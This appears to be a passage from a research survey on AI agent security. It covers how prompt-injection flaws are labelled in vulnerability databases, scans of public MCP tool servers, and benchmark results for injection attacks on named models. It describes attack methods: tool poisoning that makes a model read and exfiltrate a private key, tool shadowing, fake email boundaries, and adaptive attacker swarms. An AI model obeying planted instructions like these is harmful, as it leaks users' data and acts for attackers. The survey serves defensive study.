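Shifat and colleagues report that agent software has inherited its weaknesses from ordinary software, while Ma and colleagues report a distinct pattern. The findings are compatible because they describe different parts of an attack.

Ma and colleagues found that four injection labels (code injection, SQL injection, command injection and a general label for injection) account for 27 of their 41 cases, or 65.9%. The 75 flaws that occur in language-model software but do not need the model look much like those in conventional software, with path traversal, cross-site scripting, SSRF and resource exhaustion all common. All four injection labels already applied to ordinary programs, but the 41 cases differ from conventional flaws in how hostile text reaches the vulnerable operation.

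In the Langroid case, the last step is code injection, which can occur in any program that evaluates untrusted input. Before that step, a model turned the attacker's text into an expression, which the CWE label does not record. Shifat and colleagues make the same point about a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. The advisory correctly labels the flaw as code injection, but the label does not show that the attack goes through prompt templates. GitHub's advisories have no other field for a model's involvement, so both teams had to read the reports one by one.

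The omission follows from CWE's purpose. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* explains that most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or learned data. It also states that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

The attack's route still matters for repair. Ma and colleagues gave the 116 vulnerabilities to five automated repair systems, each paired with the same four language models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Two of the systems could work only on the Python projects. A repair succeeded only if it blocked every variant of the attack and left the normal functions working. The average success rate was 25.8% for flaws that need a model and about 36.6% for the others. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for programming language, severity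 or year separately. It narrowed when they controlled for everything at once; the odds ratio rose from 0.578 to 0.776, where 1 would mean no difference.

Two of the failures show where a repair needs to be made. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, ran SQL written by a model, which let an attacker create files on the machine. One repair system blocked queries containing certain dangerous words, but this also blocked harmless queries that used those words as names. LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's own authorisation mechanism to forbid the dangerous action. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, a repair system encoded HTML along one path that messages could take but missed another. The developers instead restored cleaning at the point of display, which every message passes through.

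Both fixes that worked are classic ones that treat the model's output as untrusted input, so they do not depend on stopping the injection. The tests replayed predetermined malicious outputs and did not measure how easily an attacker could get a live model to produce them. Such fixes are available when the chain ends in an operation that should never happen, such as a database query creating files. They help less when the planted instruction leads to a permitted action. For example, the mail tool has no bug to fix if an instruction planted in an email leads the wholesaler's assistant to send a price list to the wrong person.

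Akhond and colleagues describe the route more broadly. From the OpenClaw reports they derive six mechanisms by which familiar weaknesses become agent failures:

| Mechanism | What happens | Related weakness groups |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the boundary between instructions and data | An email, web page or document changes the agent's behaviour | Injection |
| Privilege expansion through tools | The model triggers a tool with broader rights than the request needs | Access control, unsafe execution |
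| Exposure through persistent context | Sensitive data gets from the agent's stored or working context into answers, logs or tool results | Exposure, secrets |
| Transfer of trust to skills and plugins | Other people's code and instructions become part of the trusted environment | Unsafe execution |
| Resource use amplified by autonomy | An always-on agent keeps retrying or calling tools while nobody is watching | Resource consumption |
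| Weak observability and approval | Users cannot tell what the agent did or why, or stop it beforehand | Missing logs, alerts and approvals |

These mechanisms are the team's interpretation of the reports, and the team gives no counts for them. Some are newer than others. Privilege expansion through tools and the collapse of the boundary between instructions and data both depend on a model. Plugins that inherit a program's rights, runaway background jobs and missing logs were problems before agents existed, even if autonomy makes them worse. None of the six mechanisms draws on the network group. Leaving an interface open to the internet is the same mistake whether or not there is a model behind it.

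### CWE's entry for prompt injection

The CWE label *CWE-1427*, which MITRE added in November 2024 as a type of command injection, can record part of the attack route. It covers applications that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions.

The entry fits direct prompt injection best. Under its guidance, a different label may be needed when the main problem is a jailbreak or, as in indirect injection, a prompt built from third-party sources that the application should not have trusted. It is therefore unclear whether the entry covers planted emails and web pages, which are among the most important routes into an agent.

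The entry's advice on prevention is also more optimistic than the theory supports. It rates sanitising user input as highly effective. In its first example, an application asks a chatbot to compare two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds a request for a poem. The developer can stop this by accepting only text in the format of a CWE number. An assistant that reads email has no such format to check against, so this remedy does not refute David C's argument that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

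In April 2026 MITRE put CWE-1427 in the category of weaknesses specific to AI. That category contained only four of the nearly 1,000 weaknesses on the list. The other three concern adversarial changes to the input of recognition systems, failure to check the output of generative AI, and insecure settings for running a model. A companion category, MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, covers faults that are also common in software without AI.

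People who publish vulnerability records rarely use CWE-1427, MITRE's label for prompt injection. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 records with the label in early December 2026, two years after MITRE introduced it. VulnCheck alone, which issues CVE records, had published 10,299 of all kinds in the previous 180 days. If the sample by Shifat and colleagues is representative, about 47 of the 260 relevant GitHub advisories from one year involved prompt injection. Their definition is broader than CWE-1427's, but the comparison suggests that many suitable flaws never receive the label.

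Some flaws receive it by mistake. One of the 32 records describes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that could let a logged-in user gain administrator rights through a badly specified call to a software library, with no mention of a language model.

Publishers also disagree about which part of an attack chain to label. Vibe-Trading, an open-source agent, had tools that passed on the model's commands without a list of permitted ones or an approval step, so text planted in a document or web page could make it run operating system commands with full rights. Its record has only the prompt-injection label, which leaves out the indirect route and the missing control on commands. A record for Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted development environment, has labels for both prompt injection and operating system command injection. The spacy-llm advisory has only the label for the weakness in the code. A researcher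 who counts only one kind of label will therefore miss some of these attacks.

The label also doesn't indicate severity. The Vibe-Trading flaw scores 8.8 out of 10, while a flaw in Vikunja, a task manager, scores 3.7. Project members could put instructions into titles and task descriptions, which Vikunja then placed among a coding agent's trusted instructions. An attacker needed write access to the project, and the publisher judged the likely harm to be small.

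### Flaws that never get a record

All three studies looked at open-source software, where outsiders can inspect the code and discuss faults in public. Many companies, however, use agents hosted by a provider. The Kiro Web record shows that flaws in hosted services can receive CVE numbers, but Amazon had already fixed the problem and customers had nothing to install. A provider in that position has less reason to publish a record than a maintainer who needs thousands of users to update. It is unknown how many providers fix such flaws without disclosing them.

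Vulnerability databases also omit many mistakes in a company's own setup, because a CVE record describes a flaw in a product. When the wholesaler's database tool logs in with an account that has access to every region, the database, the agent framework and the model may all be working as designed, so there is no faulty version to record. The OpenClaw reports suggest that access problems are common, but CVE counts will mostly leave out those caused by a company's own setup.

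Finally, the records reflect where researchers have looked. Huntr pays researchers to report flaws in the components it lists, which draws their attention to those components and to faults they can demonstrate. A planted instruction that works on one attempt in twenty, or stops working when the provider updates the model, is harder to document as a flaw in a particular version. The databases therefore cannot establish how common prompt injection is.

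## What scans of public tool servers found

Researchers who scan public MCP servers mostly find missing authentication and classic code flaws. Tool descriptions that attackers wrote to manipulate a model seem rare in public registries. Scans also cover servers with no reported vulnerabilities, so they can show how common flaws are, which vulnerability databases cannot. However, the published rates differ widely.

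### How a server describes its tools

An MCP client is the part of an agent's software that connects to servers. When it connects, it requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema listing the parameters and their types. The client puts all of this into the model's context and later adds the results of any tool calls.

A tool server has two attack surfaces. Its code can have SQL injection or any other classic vulnerability, and its tool descriptions, which the model reads as guidance on when and how to use each tool, can contain hostile instructions. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, point out that the tool runs on the server but hostile text takes effect on the client's side, in the model's reasoning. The MCP specification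 does not require clients to check descriptions, and five of the seven clients they tested had no static check.

A local server runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, while a remote server accepts requests over the web. Internet scans reach only remote servers, but studies of source code can cover both kinds.

### Servers without authentication

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They kept the 7,973 that answered an MCP handshake correctly, and a manual check of 100 found one mistake. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no authentication and 29% used a fixed token or key. The other 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets users log in and give a program limited access to their accounts.

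In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries and MCP directories. Over four scans in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 production servers and tested 414 of them, and 380 of those tested (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

The 91.8% of servers without OAuth were not necessarily open to everyone, because they may still require a token or key. Padilla reports the number of open servers for only one scan, in which 106 of 464 (22.8%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. Zhou and colleagues report 69.55% where Padilla reports 91.8%. Padilla's selection probably explains part of the gap, because it favours servers without OAuth. Padilla excluded servers that answered with authentication errors from testing, and describes the tested servers as having no authentication requirement.

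Padilla also counted 687 tool instances across the 640 servers that offered to run shell commands without access controls. Anyone who can reach such a tool may be able to run commands on its host machine without involving a model. One server can offer many of these tools, and Padilla gave at most 41 servers in any one scan a critical rating, which the paper equates with unauthenticated shell execution. The tool count relies on names, descriptions and parameters, and Padilla sent nothing stronger than harmless test commands, so some of the tools might not have given an attacker control of the machine.

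Some servers lack authentication partly because the first MCP specification, from November 2024, did not require it, as developers mainly used the protocol to connect local programs. A March 2025 revision introduced OAuth for remote servers but kept authentication optional. Padilla blames setup tools that produce an open web server by default, and compares them to early versions of the Elasticsearch and Redis databases, which also accepted network connections without a password.

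Using OAuth does not guarantee that a server is secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked data or account takeover. The team had started with 1,118 candidates and removed duplicates and servers it could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the result may not hold for better-protected servers.

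How much harm an open server can do depends on what it gives access to. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer-management system, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The wholesaler's database tool would hold similar information.

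Neither scan shows whether attackers had used any of these openings, because that evidence would be in the operators' logs. The scans also missed servers on companies' private networks, where the wholesaler would probably run its database tool. Private servers might be safer because outsiders cannot reach them directly, but companies might also build them less carefully for that reason. Padilla adds that local servers, which internet scans cannot reach, may make up most MCP deployments.

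### Flaws in the code behind the tools

Padilla's 414 tests sent requests to running servers and compared the responses. Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand and built a working demonstration of each serious one before reporting it. This process identified 68 reportable vulnerabilities, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared.

One of the public cases is SQL injection in a document-search tool, which Padilla confirmed with a test query that returned a much larger response than normal. Another is SSRF in a tool that fetched any address it received. A request to the cloud metadata service took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison address. Padilla concludes that cloud credentials were accessible, but a blocked connection that timed out could also explain the delay. The maintainer applied the usual fix, a list of permitted destinations. In a third case, a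 server pasted user input into its own model's system prompt, so this flaw, unlike the first two, depended on a model.

Four other studies looked for flaws in source code. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers, and *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 registry entries. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a census of the official MCP registry. The most recent study, *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026), used language models to search for flaws, including tools that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination.

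| Study | Servers examined | How it looked for flaws | How it checked the results | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 of 640 live remote servers, July 2026 | Test requests to running servers | One researcher's manual review | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Hasan and colleagues | Open-source projects, 343 from the official MCP collection and 1,556 from GitHub | SonarQube, a general-purpose code scanner | Language models grouped the findings into patterns, which the team matched to CWE entries | 7.2% of servers had a general vulnerability |
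| Li and Gao | Entries from six registries, June–July 2025; code from four of them | Semgrep, another code scanner, plus a check that the flaw was in a tool | Manual reading of 41 flagged servers; 37 were correct | 833 vulnerable servers |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers with available code, of 21,643 in the registry in August 2026 | 31 text patterns in eight classes | Manual labelling of 294 findings; 56% were correct | 11.1% had a high-severity finding, or about 7.6% after correction |
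| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, April–July 2025 | Language models proposed attacks, and fixed rules filtered them | Attempts to reproduce 150 reports from 100 servers; 124 succeeded | 27,123 reports, most of them unconfirmed |

### Why the percentages differ

The choice of scanner makes a large difference even when the servers are the same. Zha and colleagues ran other scanners on their sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce every report in an isolated test environment:

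| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The system by Zha and colleagues | 150 | 124 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 |

Studies also differ in what they accept as a correct finding. About 19% of Semgrep's findings in this test were correct, but Li and Gao, who also used Semgrep, put their precision at 90%. They kept only flaws located in a tool and accepted a finding if a tool's parameter reached a dangerous operation without validation, while Zha and colleagues required the attack to work.

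False positives are more common for some flaws than for others. Kraishan's patterns flagged command injection in 1.06% of servers, but only 7 of the 42 findings checked by hand were real, which lowers the estimate to 0.18%. The lower estimate still leaves out flaws that the patterns missed.

Some headline percentages are based on fewer servers than they appear to be. Hasan and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 42 servers, which is 7.2% of about 580 servers rather than of 1,899. Their counts for other code problems imply the same smaller total. Li and Gao scanned code from only four of the six registries and could not extract tools from every server, so their figure of 833 is not a share of 67,057 either. Their rates by registry ranged from 1.2% to 4.44%.

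The 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues and Kraishan's 7.6% are similar but describe different problems. Half of the servers in the first figure had exposed credentials, such as API keys left in code, while most of those in the second were open to the network without authentication.

The 27,123 reports from Zha and colleagues are the hardest to turn into a vulnerability rate. The 83% precision found in the checked sample may not apply to the rest, because the full collection produced 2.7 reports per server and the sample produced 1.5. Servers with at least 50 tools supplied 31% of the full collection's reports about tool combinations but none of those in the sample. Zha and colleagues advise against using the total to measure how common vulnerabilities are.

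The scans also cover different populations of servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes MCP marketplaces as inflated by low-value entries, and filtering these out can raise or lower a percentage. The set of live servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later.

### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. In Li and Gao's example, the description of a tool that adds two numbers contains instructions for the model to first read the user's private key file and pass its contents as an extra parameter. The model reads the file with the client's file-reading tool, then sends the key to the attacker's server in an ordinary addition request.

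A poisoned tool can cause harm without running, because the model reads all the tool descriptions together and one description can change how the model uses another tool. Li and Gao call this tool shadowing. The description of a currency converter installed by the wholesaler could contain text that redirects the assistant's outgoing mail. Clients can ask users to approve each call, but Huang and colleagues found that some approval windows hide long parameters unless the user scrolls sideways. People who approve many requests also tend to stop reading them.

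Estimates of how common tool poisoning is vary even more than those for code flaws. Hasan and colleagues report potential poisoning in 5.5% of servers, which is four of the 73 that they managed to scan with a specialised tool. With a sample this small, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%.

Li and Gao flagged 18 servers for suspicious tool descriptions. Most of the servers were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable one for teaching. In five, the flagged text was only an instruction to use another tool. One email tool's description, for example, included an instruction to mark messages as handled afterwards. Descriptions are meant to explain how to use a tool, so an instruction in one is not suspicious in itself.

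Kraishan found no poisoned descriptions and calculated an upper limit of 0.027% on the share of servers with them, based on all 14,353 servers. That limit is too low because the search needed tool definitions, and the scanner recovered these from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. Padilla's software flagged 47 of 414 servers (11.4%) for tool poisoning, but its tests covered more than hostile text, including tool lists that changed without notice between two requests. Padilla treats the counts for each category as estimates that may change.

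The two larger studies are better evidence on public registries and suggest that openly malicious descriptions are rare there. Both searched for known patterns, such as phrases telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, so they could have missed subtler wording.

### Tools that change after approval

In what researchers call a rug pull, a user approves a harmless tool and its operator later changes the tool's description or code. Li and Gao note that clients fetch the latest descriptions when they restart, without validating them, and that a common launch command can download the newest version of a local server each time it runs.

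Kraishan tried to measure such changes by comparing successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers with more than one version. The registry does not record tool definitions, so the comparison covers only each server's general description, packages and network address. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had a "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. Any rewording of the general description counts as silent, so many of these changes may be harmless edits.

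The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan assumes that most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan attributes both the changes and the findings to immature development practices.

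Malicious packages in software registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) also exploit the fact that a package's content can change while its name stays the same. An attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a harmful update, or registers a name that resembles a popular one. Li and Gao found similar openings in MCP registries. For 212 listed servers, the owner's GitHub account no longer existed and anyone could have registered its name. Another 304 were open to hijacking because their owners had renamed their accounts. Li and Gao do not report that anyone had exploited these openings.

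Local servers are most like ordinary software packages, and many of them are npm packages. A user can pin such a package to a fixed version so that its code stays the same. A malicious author of a local server also has less need for tool poisoning, because the server's code already runs with the user's permissions.

A remote server, unlike a package, gives the user no copy to inspect, and its operator can replace the code and descriptions at any time without changing the address. A code scanner may also miss a poisoned description, which is plain text that causes harm only if a model follows it.

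Users have little information to help them choose a safe server. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 servers, found that popularity and verification badges do not reliably indicate security, and Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of flaws. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that clients ask for approval again when a server moves to a new host. Until these changes are made, clients could record a server's host and a digital fingerprint of its package at first use, and warn the user if either changes. This would not detect a remote server that changes its tools without moving, or a description that was malicious from the start.

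## Experiments on prompt injection

Controlled experiments can measure how often a model follows a planted instruction, which scans and vulnerability records cannot. The rates they report depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), found that attack texts from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In the same report, attackers who could revise their text after each failure hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios.

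### How a test works

To test the wholesaler's assistant, a researcher could give it a user task, such as finding out whether Harbour Foods has answered. She then chooses an attacker's goal, such as sending a customer record to an outside address, and plants text meant to achieve it in the email the assistant will read. Simulated tools replace the real mailbox and database. After the run, software checks whether the record was sent and, separately, whether the assistant finished the user's task.

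He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use three scores that are common in this field:

- The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Benign utility is the share of runs without any attack in which the agent completes the user's task.

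An agent that stops working whenever an email looks suspicious would have a very low attack success rate but be of little use. An agent can also complete the user's task and carry out the attacker's instructions in the same run. One specially trained model tested by He and colleagues completed the user's task in 92.5% of attacked runs, although the attacker succeeded in 30% of them.

The attacker's goal also affects the result. Most tests use openly malicious goals, which a model may refuse because it recognises the harm. Kurakin and colleagues instead chose harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the planted text tries to make the agent record blood pressure readings. A model that does so has followed instructions in a tool result, regardless of its security knowledge. The team adds that harmless-looking steps can combine into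 an attack, as when an agent lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, became the early standard. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack, and pairs 97 user tasks with a set of attacker goals. Its attacks are fixed, meaning that the test inserts prewritten text unchanged. By mid-2025 such attacks no longer worked on new frontier models, according to Kurakin and colleagues.

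Researchers still use AgentDojo's tasks, but with stronger attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds two automated attack methods to AgentDojo. One uses the model's internal parameters to optimise the planted text, so it works only on models whose parameters are public. In the other, a second language model rewrites the text and develops the most promising versions further. Newer benchmarks also use longer tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) combines 40 such tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tests 19 models in 41,824 runs. More capable models were not necessarily more robust, and models rarely refused a planted instruction explicitly.

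In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the agent reacts and changes the text accordingly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured both kinds on the same 1,024 web tasks. Each test began with the original text and allowed up to 64 attempts. Some goals only required the agent to give the user a manipulated answer, while others required it to change something in an application. The results for four of the seven models were:

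| Model | Original text | Adapted, change goals | Adapted, answer goals | Adapted, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |

The fixed attacks also rank the models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as robust as Sonnet 5 on the original texts, but adaptive attackers hijacked GPT-5.5 twice as often as they hijacked Sonnet 5. *PISmith* (2026) reports an even larger gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on the small model GPT-5-nano. Every fixed attack failed, while an attacker model trained by trial and error succeeded 95% of the time.

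Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker from 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent could test up to 20 texts per scenario, for a maximum of 320 attempts. The agents shared notes and could see which texts had come closest to working. Older Gemini models used as attackers broke almost none of the Gemini 4 Argon scenarios within 150 attempts, but Argon broke 13 of 100 when it attacked itself. It was better than the weaker attackers at making the planted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. A model's measured robustness can therefore fall when better attackers become available, even if the model hasn't changed.

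### Current success rates

In Anthropic's published results, the success rate of prompt injection depends strongly on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Later models resisted prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark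 for indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, says the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports.

The table lists these figures with Google's and with older results for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The third column distinguishes repeated attempts from adaptive ones, because repeated attempts are not necessarily adaptive.

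| Model | Setting | Kind of attack | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulated tools, no safeguards outside the model | Adaptive | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | Adaptive | 150 / 320 | 66% / 90% |
| Kimi K3 | Same | Adaptive | 150 / 320 | 95% / 99% |
| GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Same | Adaptive | 150 / 320 | 99% / 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Repeated | 15 | 2.0% |
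| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Repeated | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Repeated | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Repeated | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |

This table does not show whether Claude or Gemini is more robust, because the tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts differ between tests. Comparisons within one test are safer. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose parameters anyone can download, score well on general capability tests but resisted almost none of the attacks here. This supports the finding in *INFUSE* that capability alone does not make a model robust.

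The closest comparable figures for OpenAI's models come from outside researchers. One is the 65.23% for GPT-5.5. Another comes from He and colleagues, who tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI trained to rank instructions by their source. An adaptive search with up to 248 attempts hijacked the model in 37 of 40 cases.

Public competitions use human attackers. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that participants in one Gray Swan contest broke all 50 agents, which came from ten leading laboratories. They caused 60,000 policy violations, about one for every 25 chats. A later contest allowed only indirect injection and required attackers to keep the user from noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

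The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, helped design the later contest. Staff from both helped write the paper on it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The results are therefore somewhat independent of any single company, although the companies whose models were tested took part in the work.

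### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can send a hundred emails would thus probably succeed with an attack that fails 99 times out of 100.

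Real attempts are not independent, and the results for Opus 4.5 show how far the formula can miss:

| Attempts | Predicted from a 4.7% single-attempt rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks would always succeed in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19. The success rate would then stay at 5% however often the attacker tried. Repeated attempts on one scenario involve the same model, tools and goal, so after one failure, another is more likely.

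Learning has the opposite effect. In the tests on Gemini 4 Argon, the attackers broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and another 21 in the following 170. At a steady rate, they would have broken about 13 in the second batch. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with attackers that improve with practice. Lessons also carry over between scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started without stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save each successful strategy for later scenarios.

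An injected text that works against one company's assistant may well work against another that uses the same model. Some weaknesses are also shared across models. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven models in 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%), although the attackers had adapted their texts to each model separately. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks in the earlier Gray Swan contest also worked on other models.

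### What the benchmarks leave out

A low success rate covers only the kinds of attack that a benchmark contains. To find the gaps, Chang and colleagues classified attacks by nine yes-or-no properties:

| Dimension | The two categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system distrusts the source, or trusts it |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text contains the attack, or several pieces do |
| Visibility | The user can see the text, or it is hidden |
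| Interpretability | A person can read it directly, or must first decode or translate it |
| Conditionality | It applies at once, or only if some condition holds |
| Agent state | It affects the current session, or changes memory or settings for later ones |
| Topic | It departs from the subject of the user's task, or stays on it |
| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content |
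| Original task | It disrupts the user's task, or lets the agent complete it |

The nine dimensions form 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 in total. The team compared nine benchmarks and found that 19 of these combinations (13.2%) appeared in none of them. The gaps are concentrated among attacks that take more work to construct or need special features in the target, such as memory. Of the 36 combinations made up only of such properties, 15 (41.7%) were missing.

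The 13.2% figure is a generous measure of coverage, because a combination counts as tested if it occurs in any of the nine benchmarks, while developers often report results from just one or two. The figure is also based on combinations of two properties, while a complete description of an attack has nine, which gives 512 possible types. A larger number of attack texts does not help much. LLMail-Inject, one of the nine benchmarks, has 208,095 attack texts but only four scenarios.

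Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted every attack. They had a language model rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. An attack of this type might make an agent report a total of $50 for a $500 invoice. The new versions succeeded against Luna in 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%). They succeeded equally often against a model that Meta had trained to resist injection, which had also resisted all the originals. The team chose Luna for its perfect score, so the increase is not typical, but it shows that a perfect score can depend on which attacks are tested.

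### Planted data that gives no instruction

Even these rewritten attacks contain instructions for the model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) examines attacks that only supply false information in a place the agent trusts.

Only part of the data an agent receives is trustworthy. In an email, for example, the mail system fills in the sender's address, while the sender controls the body. The attacker's text is always in the untrusted part. In ordinary injection, the model behaves as if that text were part of its instructions, while in data injection it behaves as if the text were part of the trusted data.

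For example, an attacker could format part of an email's body to look like the start of a second message from someone else. The mail program treats all of it as body text, but the model may parse it as two emails, one apparently from Ines's manager. The assistant then does what Ines asked, using a message that her manager never wrote. A defence that looks for foreign instructions, or checks whether the agent is still working on the user's task, would not detect this attack, because the email contains no such instructions and the agent is still doing the task.

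This resembles SQL injection in that the attacker imitates the punctuation that separates one field from another. A database accepts only exact punctuation, so a program can make the imitation harmless by escaping it (marking the characters as plain text). A language model interprets the structure only approximately, and Choi and colleagues found that models often treated even escaped characters as real boundaries.

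Across six models, the attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for tool results, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on the structure of web pages. Agent defences that held the success rate of instruction injection to 0% to 0.7% let through up to 50% of data injections. The attacker must know the format the agent uses, which the team considers realistic. These results suggest that the low attack success rates in recent system cards are weak evidence of resistance to this form of attack unless the tests included it.

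### Training on attacks

Developers can make a model more robust by attacking it, collecting the injected texts that succeed and training it to ignore them. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this training lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini without much effect on normal tasks, and warned that no model is completely immune.

More training examples do not always produce a more robust model. He and colleagues used two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and *PISmith*, on two small open models. They trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to repeat the actions it had taken when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it tried the tasks itself and earned a reward only for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The team then tested the models on 40 new cases with three unfamiliar attacks, two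 of them adaptive, and recorded the highest of the three success rates:

| Source of training attacks | Attacks collected (Qwen / Llama) | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | Qwen3-4B, supervised | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 / 1,671 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 / 1,783 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| The team's own generator | 8,299 / 2,112 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

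In three of the four settings, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The difference was large only for Qwen with reinforcement learning, at 19 cases against 11. In the other two, it was one or two cases, which could be chance.

The comparison is also between two collections, so it does not show that training made the models worse. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the untrained Qwen. The trained versions were therefore probably an improvement.

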